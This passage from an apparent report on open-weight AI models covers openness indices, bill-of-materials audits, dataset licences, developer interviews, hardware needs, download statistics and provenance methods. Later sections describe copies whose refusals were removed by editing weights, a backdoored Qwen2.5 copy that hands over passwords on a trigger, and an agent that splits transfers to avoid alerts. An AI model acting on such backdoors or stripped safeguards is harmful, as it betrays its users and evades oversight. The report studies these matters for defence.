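The two models are equally open only in their final weights, model cards and, roughly, their licences. Those are enough for a company that wants to run or adapt a chatbot, but a researcher can search the training data only for OLMo. OLMo has the main components required for Class I of the Model Openness Framework. OpenAI's model would probably not qualify even for Class III, because a few lines about the data hardly amount to a data card.

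Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, reached a similar conclusion with its own index. It gave OLMo the top score, 89 out of 100, and described gpt-oss as a prominent example of open weights with little else disclosed. OLMo's documentation also has small gaps. The European Open Source AI Index found no peer-reviewed paper for a 7-billion-parameter variant and noted that the dataset information was not all in one place.

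Releases as complete as OLMo are rare among prominent models. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Bills of materials for 97,940 models

People can audit a hundred or so models by hand, but Hugging Face hosts millions. Much larger audits are possible with AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable records of a model's parts, sources, licences and known limits. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records for 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then generated a bill of materials for each one using a tool from OWASP, a software security group. The tool gathers information from the model's page and files and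 puts it in a standard format.

The generator also calculates a completeness score out of 100. It groups the fields into five categories and awards points according to the share of fields present in each:

Score = P × the sum over categories of (fields present ÷ total fields) × maximum points

A record can earn up to 30 points for model-card information, 10 for links to outside sources, and 20 each for required fields, general metadata and basic identification. The penalty factor P equals 1 for a record with few gaps, but falls by 5% if five or more important fields are missing and by 10% or 20% if several critical ones are.

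The average score was 54.31, and every model scored between 46.6 and 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the documentation is, because every model received all 20 points for the required fields, which include the format's name and a serial number for the record. The generator can fill these in even if the model's publisher has written nothing. The model-card category depends much more on what publishers write, and the average there was 19.51%.

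| Field | Share of models with the field |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 models) |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The zeros are hard to believe, because intended use has been a standard part of model cards since researchers first proposed them. Nearly 98,000 models are unlikely to all omit it. The generator may fail to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that extraction limits could affect which fields appear. The low figures for limitations and safety may also be underestimates, but such information is probably still uncommon.

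Checking only whether a field is filled in can also overstate how well models are documented. The description field was present in 99.99% of the records, but only 211 models, or 0.22%, had a description that was more than placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues did not run a similar check on the other fields, so a limitations entry might contain a careful list of failures or a sentence copied from another model.

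Models that cite a research paper tend to be better documented. Of the 13,228 models with a paper reference, 64.93% also had declared datasets, compared with 35.35% of those without one. Among models with both a paper and a declared dataset, 49.04% had documented technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of those with neither. Erfan and colleagues treat these as associations. Adding a link to a paper would not by itself improve a model's documentation. More likely, people who write papers are used to recording their data and methods.

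However, models that follow one good documentation practice do not always follow others. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 83.62% of those without a licence documented their limitations, compared with 37.02% of those with one. Many of the unlicensed models may share a template that includes a limitations section, but the study does not establish whether they do.

Many of the 269 models with the highest score are compressed versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. But Llama and Qwen rank low in the European index, whose criteria include whether the training data and code are available. A bill of materials can score well on names and links even when neither the data nor the code is public.

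### Missing and mistaken dataset licences

Even when a model's publisher names a dataset, users need to know where its contents came from and how they may use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, audits datasets to find this out. Its paper of the same name (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the creators' licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and their error rates exceeded 50%. The errors often made a dataset look freer to use than its creator intended.

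White and colleagues cite a similar figure for datasets across Hugging Face, 72.13% of which had no licence. They also cite 64.67% for models, compared with about 27% in the bill-of-materials study by Erfan and colleagues. That study excluded models with few downloads, whose publishers may take less care, so its lower figure does not establish that publishers have improved.

Even a correct licence can mislead users about the restrictions on a dataset's source content. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), Longpre and colleagues extended their audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with restrictions on commercial use. For example, if someone collects videos from a site that forbids commercial reuse and publishes the collection under a permissive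 licence, an auditor who checks only the dataset's licence would mark it as open.

Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must now publish summaries of their training content, which gives auditors a new kind of document to check. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes assessing the quality of these summaries as well as their existence. Under this framework, a summary should be clear, accurate, consistent and useful enough for the people affected to act on it. An artist, for example, might need to know whether a developer had used a particular website. Assessing quality is a better test than checking whether a field contains text, but it requires more human judgement and would be hard to apply to 97,940 models.

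### How far to trust the scores

Auditors differ widely in how much they count each item. Publishing a model's weights earns one point out of 100 in the Transparency Index, and weights make up two of the 15 features in the European index. Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, access to the weights and their licence can earn six points out of 18. A developer could therefore score 33 out of 100 there without disclosing anything about its data or training, while the same release would not qualify for any class under the Model Openness Framework.

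The right balance also depends on the kind of model. Researchers who adapted the European features for music models separated essential features from desirable ones. According to the European Open Source AI Index, they considered code, weights and documentation more essential than packaging or API access.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld argue that no simple definition will suffice, so their European Open Source AI Index lets readers filter and compare models by feature, or download the scores and apply their own priorities. White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because a class gives developers a definite set of components to release. Their framework is therefore more useful to a developer planning a release, while the European index is better for someone who needs a particular component.

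Wan and colleagues have tried to stop companies from earning points with uninformative answers. In earlier editions, a company could satisfy an indicator by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish the code and prompts.

But they also added a rule that lets a company earn a point for information it does not have if it admits this and names whoever does. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use, but it means that a high score does not always make the information public. IBM, for instance, scored 80% on usage data even though it reported lacking information from the businesses that deploy its model about how much they use it and for what.

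A well-documented model is not necessarily safe. A company earns the Transparency Index's point for risk thresholds by publishing them, however high they are. A model with no safeguards could reach Class I of the Model Openness Framework. White and colleagues accept this and place safety and security outside the framework's scope. They argue that openness still helps because access to a model's data and code lets outsiders audit it.

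Few developers make audits easy. Only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. IBM was the only company to publish enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

Documentation for open-weight models can also become outdated when someone modifies a copy. If a model card accurately describes which requests the original model refuses, it will be wrong about a copy that has been trained to stop refusing them. White and colleagues' configuration file has fields for the original model and any later training, which could help people trace such changes. But the publisher of the modified copy has to fill them in, and no central authority checks the entries.

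## Interviews and workshops on missing data, hardware and safety tools

An audit can show that a developer published no training data, but researchers have to ask developers why a component is missing, for example whether they feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect an investment. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included Meta's Llama, AI2's OLMo, the Polish model Bielik and Masakhane, a volunteer group that works on African languages.

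The researchers began with 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. This list contained no community-run projects, so they added several they already knew. The resulting sample covers a wide range of projects but isn't representative. If three of the 17 people had blamed copyright for a missing dataset, that wouldn't show that copyright stops 18% of open developers. The researchers also looked for mature projects, so they probably didn't meet teams that gave up because they couldn't get data or computing power. Interviews like these are good evidence of what causes a gap and which gaps developers most want filled, but they can't show how common a gap is.

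### How the projects work and what they keep back

Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five types according to who runs them. Companies such as Meta and Hugging Face develop models internally, and outsiders mostly take part by adapting the models after release. Research institutes work alone or in groups, usually with public money. In Germany, ten organisations developed the Teuken model under a grant agreement that gave each a defined role. Volunteer projects are sponsored by a nonprofit or a company, which tends to keep control of the expensive parts. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in the BigScience Workshop, which created BLOOM, but only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the French supercomputer that trained it, and Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say.

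A project's funding influences what it publishes. Interviewees from the National Library of Norway and the Teuken project felt they owed the public their results because taxpayers had paid for them. Meta's interviewee described promoting Llama on other companies' phones, glasses and medical devices. That strategy requires Meta to publish the weights but not the data.

The projects collaborated least on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Linåker and colleagues attribute this to technical difficulty, rapid changes of plan and worries about giving away a competitive advantage. Developers were also reluctant to share datasets they had spent a lot of time cleaning. Much of their training software stayed private because it depended on other internal tools and would not have worked elsewhere. A funder who persuaded a company to publish such software would also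 have to pay somebody to adapt it.

They shared evaluations much more readily, because no team can write tests for every ability. There were exceptions in post-training too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the post-training dataset Infinity Instruct, which outside developers used to train more than 130 models within three months. When a developer withholds such components, others may repeat the work. A lab at the Chinese company Ant Group set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 because DeepSeek had released the weights without the datasets or training software.

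### Why training data is scarce

Copyright came up both in the interviews and at a forum in Paris in May 2025, organised by the Eclipse Foundation and the open-source group GOSIM. *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025) summarises the discussion for the Linux Foundation. One panellist considered data among the hardest problems and pointed out that open-source software depends on copyright. Programmers can license their code to everyone because they own the copyright in it, but model developers usually don't own the copyright in the books and articles they train on, so they can't license that material to others.

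The forum's report does not name the panellists, so readers can't tell how many of them held a given view or what interests they had. It is also not fully independent of the interview study, since Osborne worked on both. The agreement between the two sources about copyright is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears, though other evidence supports the same conclusion, including the audits that found missing or mistaken licences on most datasets.

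Developers have found a partial solution for computer code. Software Heritage, a nonprofit that maintains the largest archive of open-source code, allows people to train models on the archive if they release the model openly, identify the training data precisely and let programmers opt out. The BigCode project followed these rules when it developed the model StarCoder2, then published its filtered data as The Stack v2. This approach would be harder to use for novels or newspapers, whose owners rarely offer open licences.

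Copyright reform would not persuade developers who keep data secret for commercial reasons to release it. Interviewees said that preparing a good dataset takes a lot of work, receives less attention and money than training a model, and produces something competitors would want. Linåker and colleagues found that sharing worked better when partners agreed on terms in advance, for example when a company supplied data and a university contributed expertise. Such agreements help the partners but don't necessarily produce a public dataset.

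For smaller languages, the data may not exist in usable form, or local researchers may not be able to afford it. The interviewee from Masakhane said people had collected many African datasets over the years, but African universities found them too expensive. Masakhane's members decided to create their own. The nonprofit Cohere for AI recruited more than 3,000 contributors for Aya, a project covering 101 languages, and found that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help. AI Singapore works with Google Research to record and transcribe speech in Southeast Asian languages.

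Masakhane's volunteers left when their jobs or lives changed, so the group decided to hire a community manager, and its interviewee urged other projects to pay contributors fairly. Participants in the Paris forum wanted governments to fund datasets for both training and testing models in smaller languages. Without test data, a developer can't tell how well a model handles Javanese, for example.

An interviewee from AI2 gave an example of how published training data helps researchers explain model failures. Some language models fail in strange but repeatable ways when given particular word fragments. Outside researchers traced at least some of these failures to fragments that had rarely appeared in training. They could check this explanation far more easily on models with public training data, and AI2 used the finding to improve its own models. Few prominent developers besides AI2 publish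 their training data.

### Open hardware

Open hardware consists of designs that anyone may study, change and manufacture. For an AI chip, the design covers the instruction set (the commands the chip can run) and the circuits that carry them out. The chip also needs a driver, which lets a computer control it, and a compiler, which translates a model's calculations into the chip's commands. Each part can be open while the others are closed. RISC-V, for example, is an open instruction set, but companies may use it in secret chip designs. Nvidia publishes some of its driver code but keeps CUDA, its main software for programming its chips, proprietary. AMD publishes most of its equivalent software but not its chip designs.

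Complete open designs for AI chips exist, including Nvidia's NVDLA and Gemmini from the University of California, Berkeley, but they are suited to research and small devices. The largest open-weight models still depend on proprietary chips. For example, the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and the guides published by two open-source programs for running models, SGLang's *GLM-5.3* and vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, cover chips from Nvidia and AMD. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai also lists Huawei's Ascend chips. Users can therefore choose between suppliers, but none of the three publishes the designs of these chips. The Gap Map's 20 hardware projects reduce this dependence only if one of them can replace a data-centre chip.

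Users who switch chip suppliers may also lose features. GLM-5.3 can draft several word fragments ahead and then check them together, which speeds up its answers. SGLang turns this feature off for AMD chips because part of the necessary code has not yet passed testing on them, but vLLM's instructions for AMD turn it on. The problem is unfinished software, which programmers can fix without access to a chip's design.

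### The memory needed to run GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters according to vLLM, or 753 billion according to the data in its files. It uses only about 39 billion of them for each word fragment, because it consists largely of specialised sections called experts and activates 8 of the 256 at a time. This reduces the amount of calculation more than the memory needed, because all the experts have to be available in case the next fragment requires different ones.

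The size of the weights is easy to estimate:

Size in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At full precision each parameter takes 16 bits, so 753 billion parameters need about 1,506 GB. The actual file is 1,508 GB. People can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely, though this reduces its quality somewhat. The sizes below come from Cornelißen, SGLang, vLLM, the compression specialist Unsloth and, for the 8-bit version, JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*.

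| Version | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,508 GB | A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips |
| 8-bit (the standard release) | About 756 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| 4-bit, for recent Nvidia chips | About 450–465 GB | A server with four Nvidia GB300 chips |
| 4-bit, for desktop computers | 365–467 GB | A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory |
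| 2-bit | 239 GB | A desktop machine with 256 GB of memory |
| 1-bit | 217 GB | A machine with at least 223 GB of memory |

The smallest version is larger than its name suggests. At one bit per parameter it would take up only 94 GB, but the actual file averages about 2.3 bits, presumably because Unsloth stores the more sensitive parts at higher precision. Unsloth reports about 76% "top-1 accuracy" for this version and 81% for the 2-bit one. This probably measures how often the compressed model chooses the same next word fragment as the original, not how well it performs on real tasks.

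A model needs memory for each conversation as well as for its weights, and longer conversations need more. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves about 370 GB after loading the standard version. To use GLM-5.3's full limit of about a million word fragments, vLLM recommends eight B200 chips, which have 1,440 GB in total. A company serving many customers at once needs even more, and NVIDIA specifies 16 to 24 H200 chips in its instructions for a serving cluster.

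Cornelißen puts the price of the 512 GB Mac at just over €10,000, so a determined individual can own a machine that loads a moderately compressed copy, though using it may be tedious. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, the user SlavikF describes running a 3-bit copy of GLM-5.2 at about four word fragments a second on a workstation with 384 GB of ordinary memory and one powerful graphics card. GLM-5.3 should run at roughly the same speed, because the two models have the same base, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. At that speed an answer of 1,000 fragments takes more than four minutes, and GLM-5.3 normally reasons at length before it answers. One test on one machine is weak evidence about other desktops, but Cornelißen also concludes that the model is practical mainly for hosting companies and businesses with their own clusters.

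Smaller models are much easier to run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, and a 3-bit copy runs on devices with 128 GB of memory, according to Unsloth. By the formula above, even a 4-bit copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 1,400 GB.

An open chip design would not solve the problem of cost. If Nvidia published the H200's design, a university would still need a factory to make the chips and money to buy and power them. Over time, competing manufacturers might bring prices down, and buyers would depend less on one company. But researchers who need to train a model this year would gain more from free access to a proprietary machine. Several of the interviewed projects started that way. France provided the supercomputer for BLOOM, Poland provided one for Bielik, and Teuken's developers used 800,000 hours of publicly funded chip time.

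The interviewees and the Paris panellists mostly asked for this kind of access. An interviewee from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, said that most organisations do not own enough hardware to train a language model. Osborne records a similar complaint from researchers who want to reproduce one. Some panellists also worried about dependence, and one said that Europe relies on others for everything from chips to cloud services. Another called for open hardware designs for AI on small devices. A government that wants to help should decide whether it is trying to reduce dependence or give researchers more computing time, since the same money may not do both.

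### Missing safety tools

Safety hardly came up in the interviews. Linåker and colleagues call this striking, but they had asked about collaboration, motives and governance, so its absence doesn't show that developers ignore safety or have all the tools they need. The second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, addressed safety directly. Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, company staff and campaigners, after a working group had spent six weeks preparing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

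The participants listed the tools available for five types of harm at five stages, from collecting data to monitoring a finished system. They concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, so their list says little about expert attackers. These are the main gaps they identified for four of the five types:

| Type of harm | Data and training | Filters | Evaluation | Monitoring |
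|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Few datasets, and the ones listed are only in English | Detect only known material | No open benchmark dedicated to it | Few tools |
| Other harmful content | Datasets use incompatible categories | Mostly for English text in chatbots | Many overlapping tests, mostly of single questions | Few tools for systems in use |
| Leaks of private information | Some datasets for academic use only; too few specialised models | No gap listed | Too few benchmarks | No gap listed |
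| Attempts to bypass safeguards | Too few non-English datasets; few mature training methods | No gap listed | No gap listed | No gap listed |

For the fifth type, bias, François and colleagues list several datasets and two testing tools but no gaps. They leave the columns for training, filters and monitoring empty. Readers can't tell whether the participants found nothing or didn't look.

The table is easier to check than most workshop findings, because anyone who knows of a suitable tool can refute an entry by naming it. The organisers favour openness and had earlier coordinated a public letter calling it an "antidote" in AI safety, which is a reason for caution about their general claim that openness makes AI safer. This matters less for the list of gaps, which mostly records weaknesses in open tools.

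Missing filters matter more to users of open models. A rented closed model usually comes with some filtering of requests and answers, while a company that runs an open model has to find and connect its own filters. François and colleagues report that the available tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which adds to the cost. They also warn that a long list of tools may be misleading, since other researchers found faulty or discredited measures in many of the tools catalogued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

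The shortage of child-protection tools is partly due to legal and technical obstacles that more volunteer programmers would not remove. Possessing or sharing child abuse images is illegal in many countries, even to train a filter, and François and colleagues found no clear legal protection for such work. Existing filters compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they miss new images, including ones that an AI model has just generated. Developers may also need permission to use the filters, as they do from Microsoft for PhotoDNA.

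Better monitoring tools would help a hospital watch its own chatbot, for example by regularly retesting it against newly discovered problems, but they would not let the model's original developer see what happens on the hospital's servers.

Agents, which take actions as well as produce text, need another kind of check. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can read balances, save payment details and schedule transfers. Each ability is harmless alone, but the agent could combine them to send three payments of $9,999 at 3 a.m. instead of one payment of $30,000 that would trigger an alert. A filter that examines each action separately would miss the pattern. Some tests for agents already existed, including AgentHarm, which uses 110 malicious tasks to test whether an agent will accept a harmful request. The banking example instead requires software that monitors a sequence of actions.

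Developers have built some of the missing tools since the convening. Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, an organisation that develops and maintains open-source safety software. It now maintains Osprey, the chat company Discord's system for detecting and acting on abuse. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight filter models released in October 2025. These models classify text using rules that the user writes, so a forum for cancer patients could allow frank medical discussion that a standard filter might block. They partly meet the participants' request for more adaptable filters, but they handle only text and can't give developers access to databases of known abuse images.

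## Measurements of downloads, copies and modified versions

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the company's autumn report. Its records are the best evidence of how far released models have spread, but they don't track a file after someone downloads it. When a hospital starts running an open model on its own servers, the only public sign may be one more download in the model's count. If the hospital publishes a modified version, Hugging Face may also record which model it started from.

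### Who publishes the models that people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Some of them work at Hugging Face, and the team could use its internal logs. Outsiders can see a model's current totals on the site but not its full weekly history.

The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For comparisons between countries, they also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching outdated models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloaded the small model OPT-125M in its automated tests.

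Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from China received 17.1% of downloads and those from the United States 15.8%, the first time China had led. But models from individuals with no listed affiliation received 33.8%, and those from international or online groups 23.8%. The researchers did not assign these two groups, which account for more than half of the downloads, to any country, so the gap of 1.3 percentage points is weak evidence of a Chinese lead.

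Many of those uploads are repackaged company models. Three groups that convert models into formats for home computers and other software received over 22% of the recent downloads. If someone downloads a compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen from one of them, an analyst can credit the download to either the group or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each for different analyses.

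Such choices can change the results a great deal. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported figures from the same project that gave China 44.2%, the United States 27.9% and individual users only 13.9%. These figures probably came from the project's public dashboard, which uses less precise data, and they may credit modified versions to the original developer. China leads in both sets of figures, but its share is more than twice as large in one as in the other.

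The same study measured how often people download models with published training data. Trained annotators examined 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

These percentages describe what people download, so they don't show that developers of any particular kind of model became more secretive. Part of the fall probably happened because people began downloading different kinds of models. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small research models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search, and their developers usually named their training data. People have since moved towards chatbots and image generators, whose developers often don't. Whatever the cause,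 users of popular models are now much less likely to be able to inspect the training data.

### The newest figures for China and the United States

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent models that produce text. It counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models from November 2023 to March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads across all kinds of models at 41% over roughly the last year of that period.

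The most recent download figures are for individual companies. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. It reported 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's for the year so far.

Alibaba's figure, which averages 500 million downloads a month, is hard to reconcile with the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February. Demand may have grown quickly, but the larger figure may also cover more models or more download sites. Even a third of Alibaba's figure would still be more than Google's and Meta's combined.

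Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosted models, also supports a Chinese lead. It measures how much text the models process, so repeated downloads can't inflate it. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by each month's ten most used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it has a limited range of models and users and favours models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but such a large shift is unlikely to come only from OpenRouter's choice of models.

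These totals are a poor measure of the most capable models. Where the size is known, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion, which include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, account for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a story by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 about Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. One country could therefore lead the download rankings with small models while another supplied most of the powerful ones, although Chinese developers currently lead in both.

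### Why a download is not a user

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. They also warn that a large organisation may download a model once and then run it from its own storage. A month's downloads can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people using a model.

| Who downloads the model | Raw downloads of the original | At most one per user per day | Downloads of a compressed copy | People using it |
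|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software company whose automatic test fetches it 40 times a day | 1,200 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 hobbyists, once each | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A volunteer who publishes a compressed copy | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A hosting company with 100,000 customers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **1,252** | **82** | **2,000** | **102,050** |

The automatic test accounts for 96% of the raw downloads, although nobody at the company uses the model for anything else. Limiting each user to one download a day removes most of this excess, but it leaves only 82 downloads, which is even further below the real number of users. Counting the compressed copy's downloads toward the original raises the total to 2,082. The download records cannot reveal the 100,000 customers, because only the hosting company knows about them.

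Download counts can greatly overstate the use of a small model that programmers run in tests and greatly understate the use of a large one that people mostly rent. Comparisons between models of similar size and age are more reliable. Even then, the counts don't show what people used the models for, so a regulator looking for dangerous uses would learn almost nothing from them.

According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. Examining about 45,000 of the 3 million models would therefore cover most of the visible downloads.

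### Family trees of modified models

People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can tag it to show which model they started from and whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, added an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merged it with another model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these tags for 1.86 million models and used them to link the models into family trees.

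One family tree starts with a version of IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, led to further versions, but the tree still reached five generations. Some other families extend to nearly 40 generations. If IBM found a fault in the original, it could use the tree to contact the publishers of the other 146 models, including some who had never used IBM's own release.

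Licence terms and documentation often change as people modify and share models. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between a model and its direct descendant and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, models derived from Google's Gemma often carry the Apache or MIT licence, although Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to include Google's agreement. A person who downloads such a version may never learn of Google's restrictions.

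Descendants' model cards are also about half as long as those of the models they came from, and about 30% of the descendants' cards mention automatic generation. Some shortening is reasonable, since the card for a compressed copy doesn't need to repeat the original's whole history. But fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and text generated by the fine-tuning software is unlikely to explain how.

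Laufer and colleagues also compared models' tags and other metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Two models fine-tuned from the same original resembled each other more than either resembled the original. The researchers describe this resemblance in genetic terms, but they compared metadata, not weights. Publishers who use the same fine-tuning software may end up with the same tags.

The trees depend on what uploaders declare. If someone fine-tunes Qwen and doesn't tag it as the base model, the new model appears to have no ancestor. The researchers also treat different sizes of the same release as separate families, so tracing a fault shared by two sizes of Qwen would require searching two trees.

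Counts of derivative models vary for similar reasons. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, Qwen would have had about 175,000 by the end of November, which fits the more than 170,000 reported by 凤凰网. Alibaba must have used a broader definition to claim more than 300,000, a figure Fortune reported in August.

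### Copies with their safeguards removed

Some derivatives are made to answer requests that the original model would refuse. One technique removes a model's ability to refuse by editing its weights. The number of models on Hugging Face labeled with this technique rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to an NPR story published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The total number of models on the hub grew less than threefold between the end of 2024 and July 2026, a much slower rate. WXXI News attributes the growth in these models partly to new software that automates the process, which used to require an expert.

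*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026. It covers the label NPR counted and two more, "uncensored" and the name of a tool that automates the technique. The figure is about 500 higher than NPR's for May, but some or all of that difference could come from the extra labels rather than from growth.

Both counts rely on what uploaders call their models, so they can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a single modified model may appear several times in different compressed formats, and because a label doesn't prove that the modification worked completely. Stokel-Walker describes one uploader who reported that a modified model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. The counts can be too low because uploaders don't have to label their models, and because private copies and those on other sites are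 excluded.

By either count, these models make up only about 0.2% of those on Hugging Face. Their share of use or harm may be different, because many may have hardly any downloads, like most models on the site, while one popular copy could have thousands of users. As with any downloaded model, the original developers can't see how people use these copies.

A better count would group compressed copies of the same modified model, test whether the model in each group answers harmful requests, and report downloads as well as uploads. Hugging Face could do most of this with its own records. Until someone does, the tenfold increase is good evidence that publishing these models has become easier and more common, but weak evidence of how many people use them.

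### Tracing a copy to its source

Investigators who find a suspicious model may want to know where it came from. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics among the five areas where open-weight models need better technical tools. The available methods all require access to a copy of the model, so they cannot find one on a private server.

If the uploader has not tagged the original model, investigators can test whether two models share an ancestor. One approach uses the order of the units in a network's layers. Training leaves them in an arbitrary order, so when two developers train models separately, there is no reason to expect the seventeenth unit in one to resemble the seventeenth in the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit slightly without changing their order.

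The tester measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit, then shuffles the units of one model many times and repeats the measurement. The probability of such a close match between unrelated models is then:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the real order, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, which is strong evidence of a shared origin. The result doesn't establish which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Someone hiding a copy can rearrange the units without changing how the model behaves, and the tester must then work out which units correspond before comparing them. The test also doesn't detect when a developer has trained a new model on another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

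Investigators who can only send questions to a hosted model can compare its answers with those of a suspected original. This evidence is weaker because models trained on similar data may give similar answers.

A developer can make identification easier by adding a watermark before release. In a simple version, the developer secretly assigns a plus or minus sign to each of many weights and nudges each weight slightly in that direction. To check a suspected copy, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out, while in a marked one the nudges accumulate:

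Strength of the signal ≈ (size of the nudge ÷ usual spread of the weights) × √(number of weights)

With a million weights and a nudge equal to 1% of their usual spread, the signal is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Light fine-tuning should leave most of this signal intact because its changes are unrelated to the secret signs. Heavy retraining can weaken the signal. Anyone who learns the signs can subtract the nudges, so a developer who wants to prove ownership in public has to do so without revealing the signs. Watermarks also can't help with models released without one.

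Cryptographic signing lets users check whether a file is exactly the one its publisher released. The publisher's software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of their own copy and check it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If even one weight has been changed, the fingerprint will differ and the check will fail.

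In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advised organisations that run open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The advice is quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Testing a model's answers can't prove that it matches its label, because a tampered copy may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this with a version of Qwen2.5 that handed over a project's passwords and keys when it received the trigger. In another experiment, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

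The table compares how the methods would perform in four cases.

| Case | Uploader's tags | Ancestry test on the weights | Watermark | Original publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy with an honest tag | Identify the original | Usually finds the link | Usually identifies the original | Doesn't match |
| Fine-tuned copy with no tag | No help | Usually finds the link | Usually identifies the original | Doesn't match |
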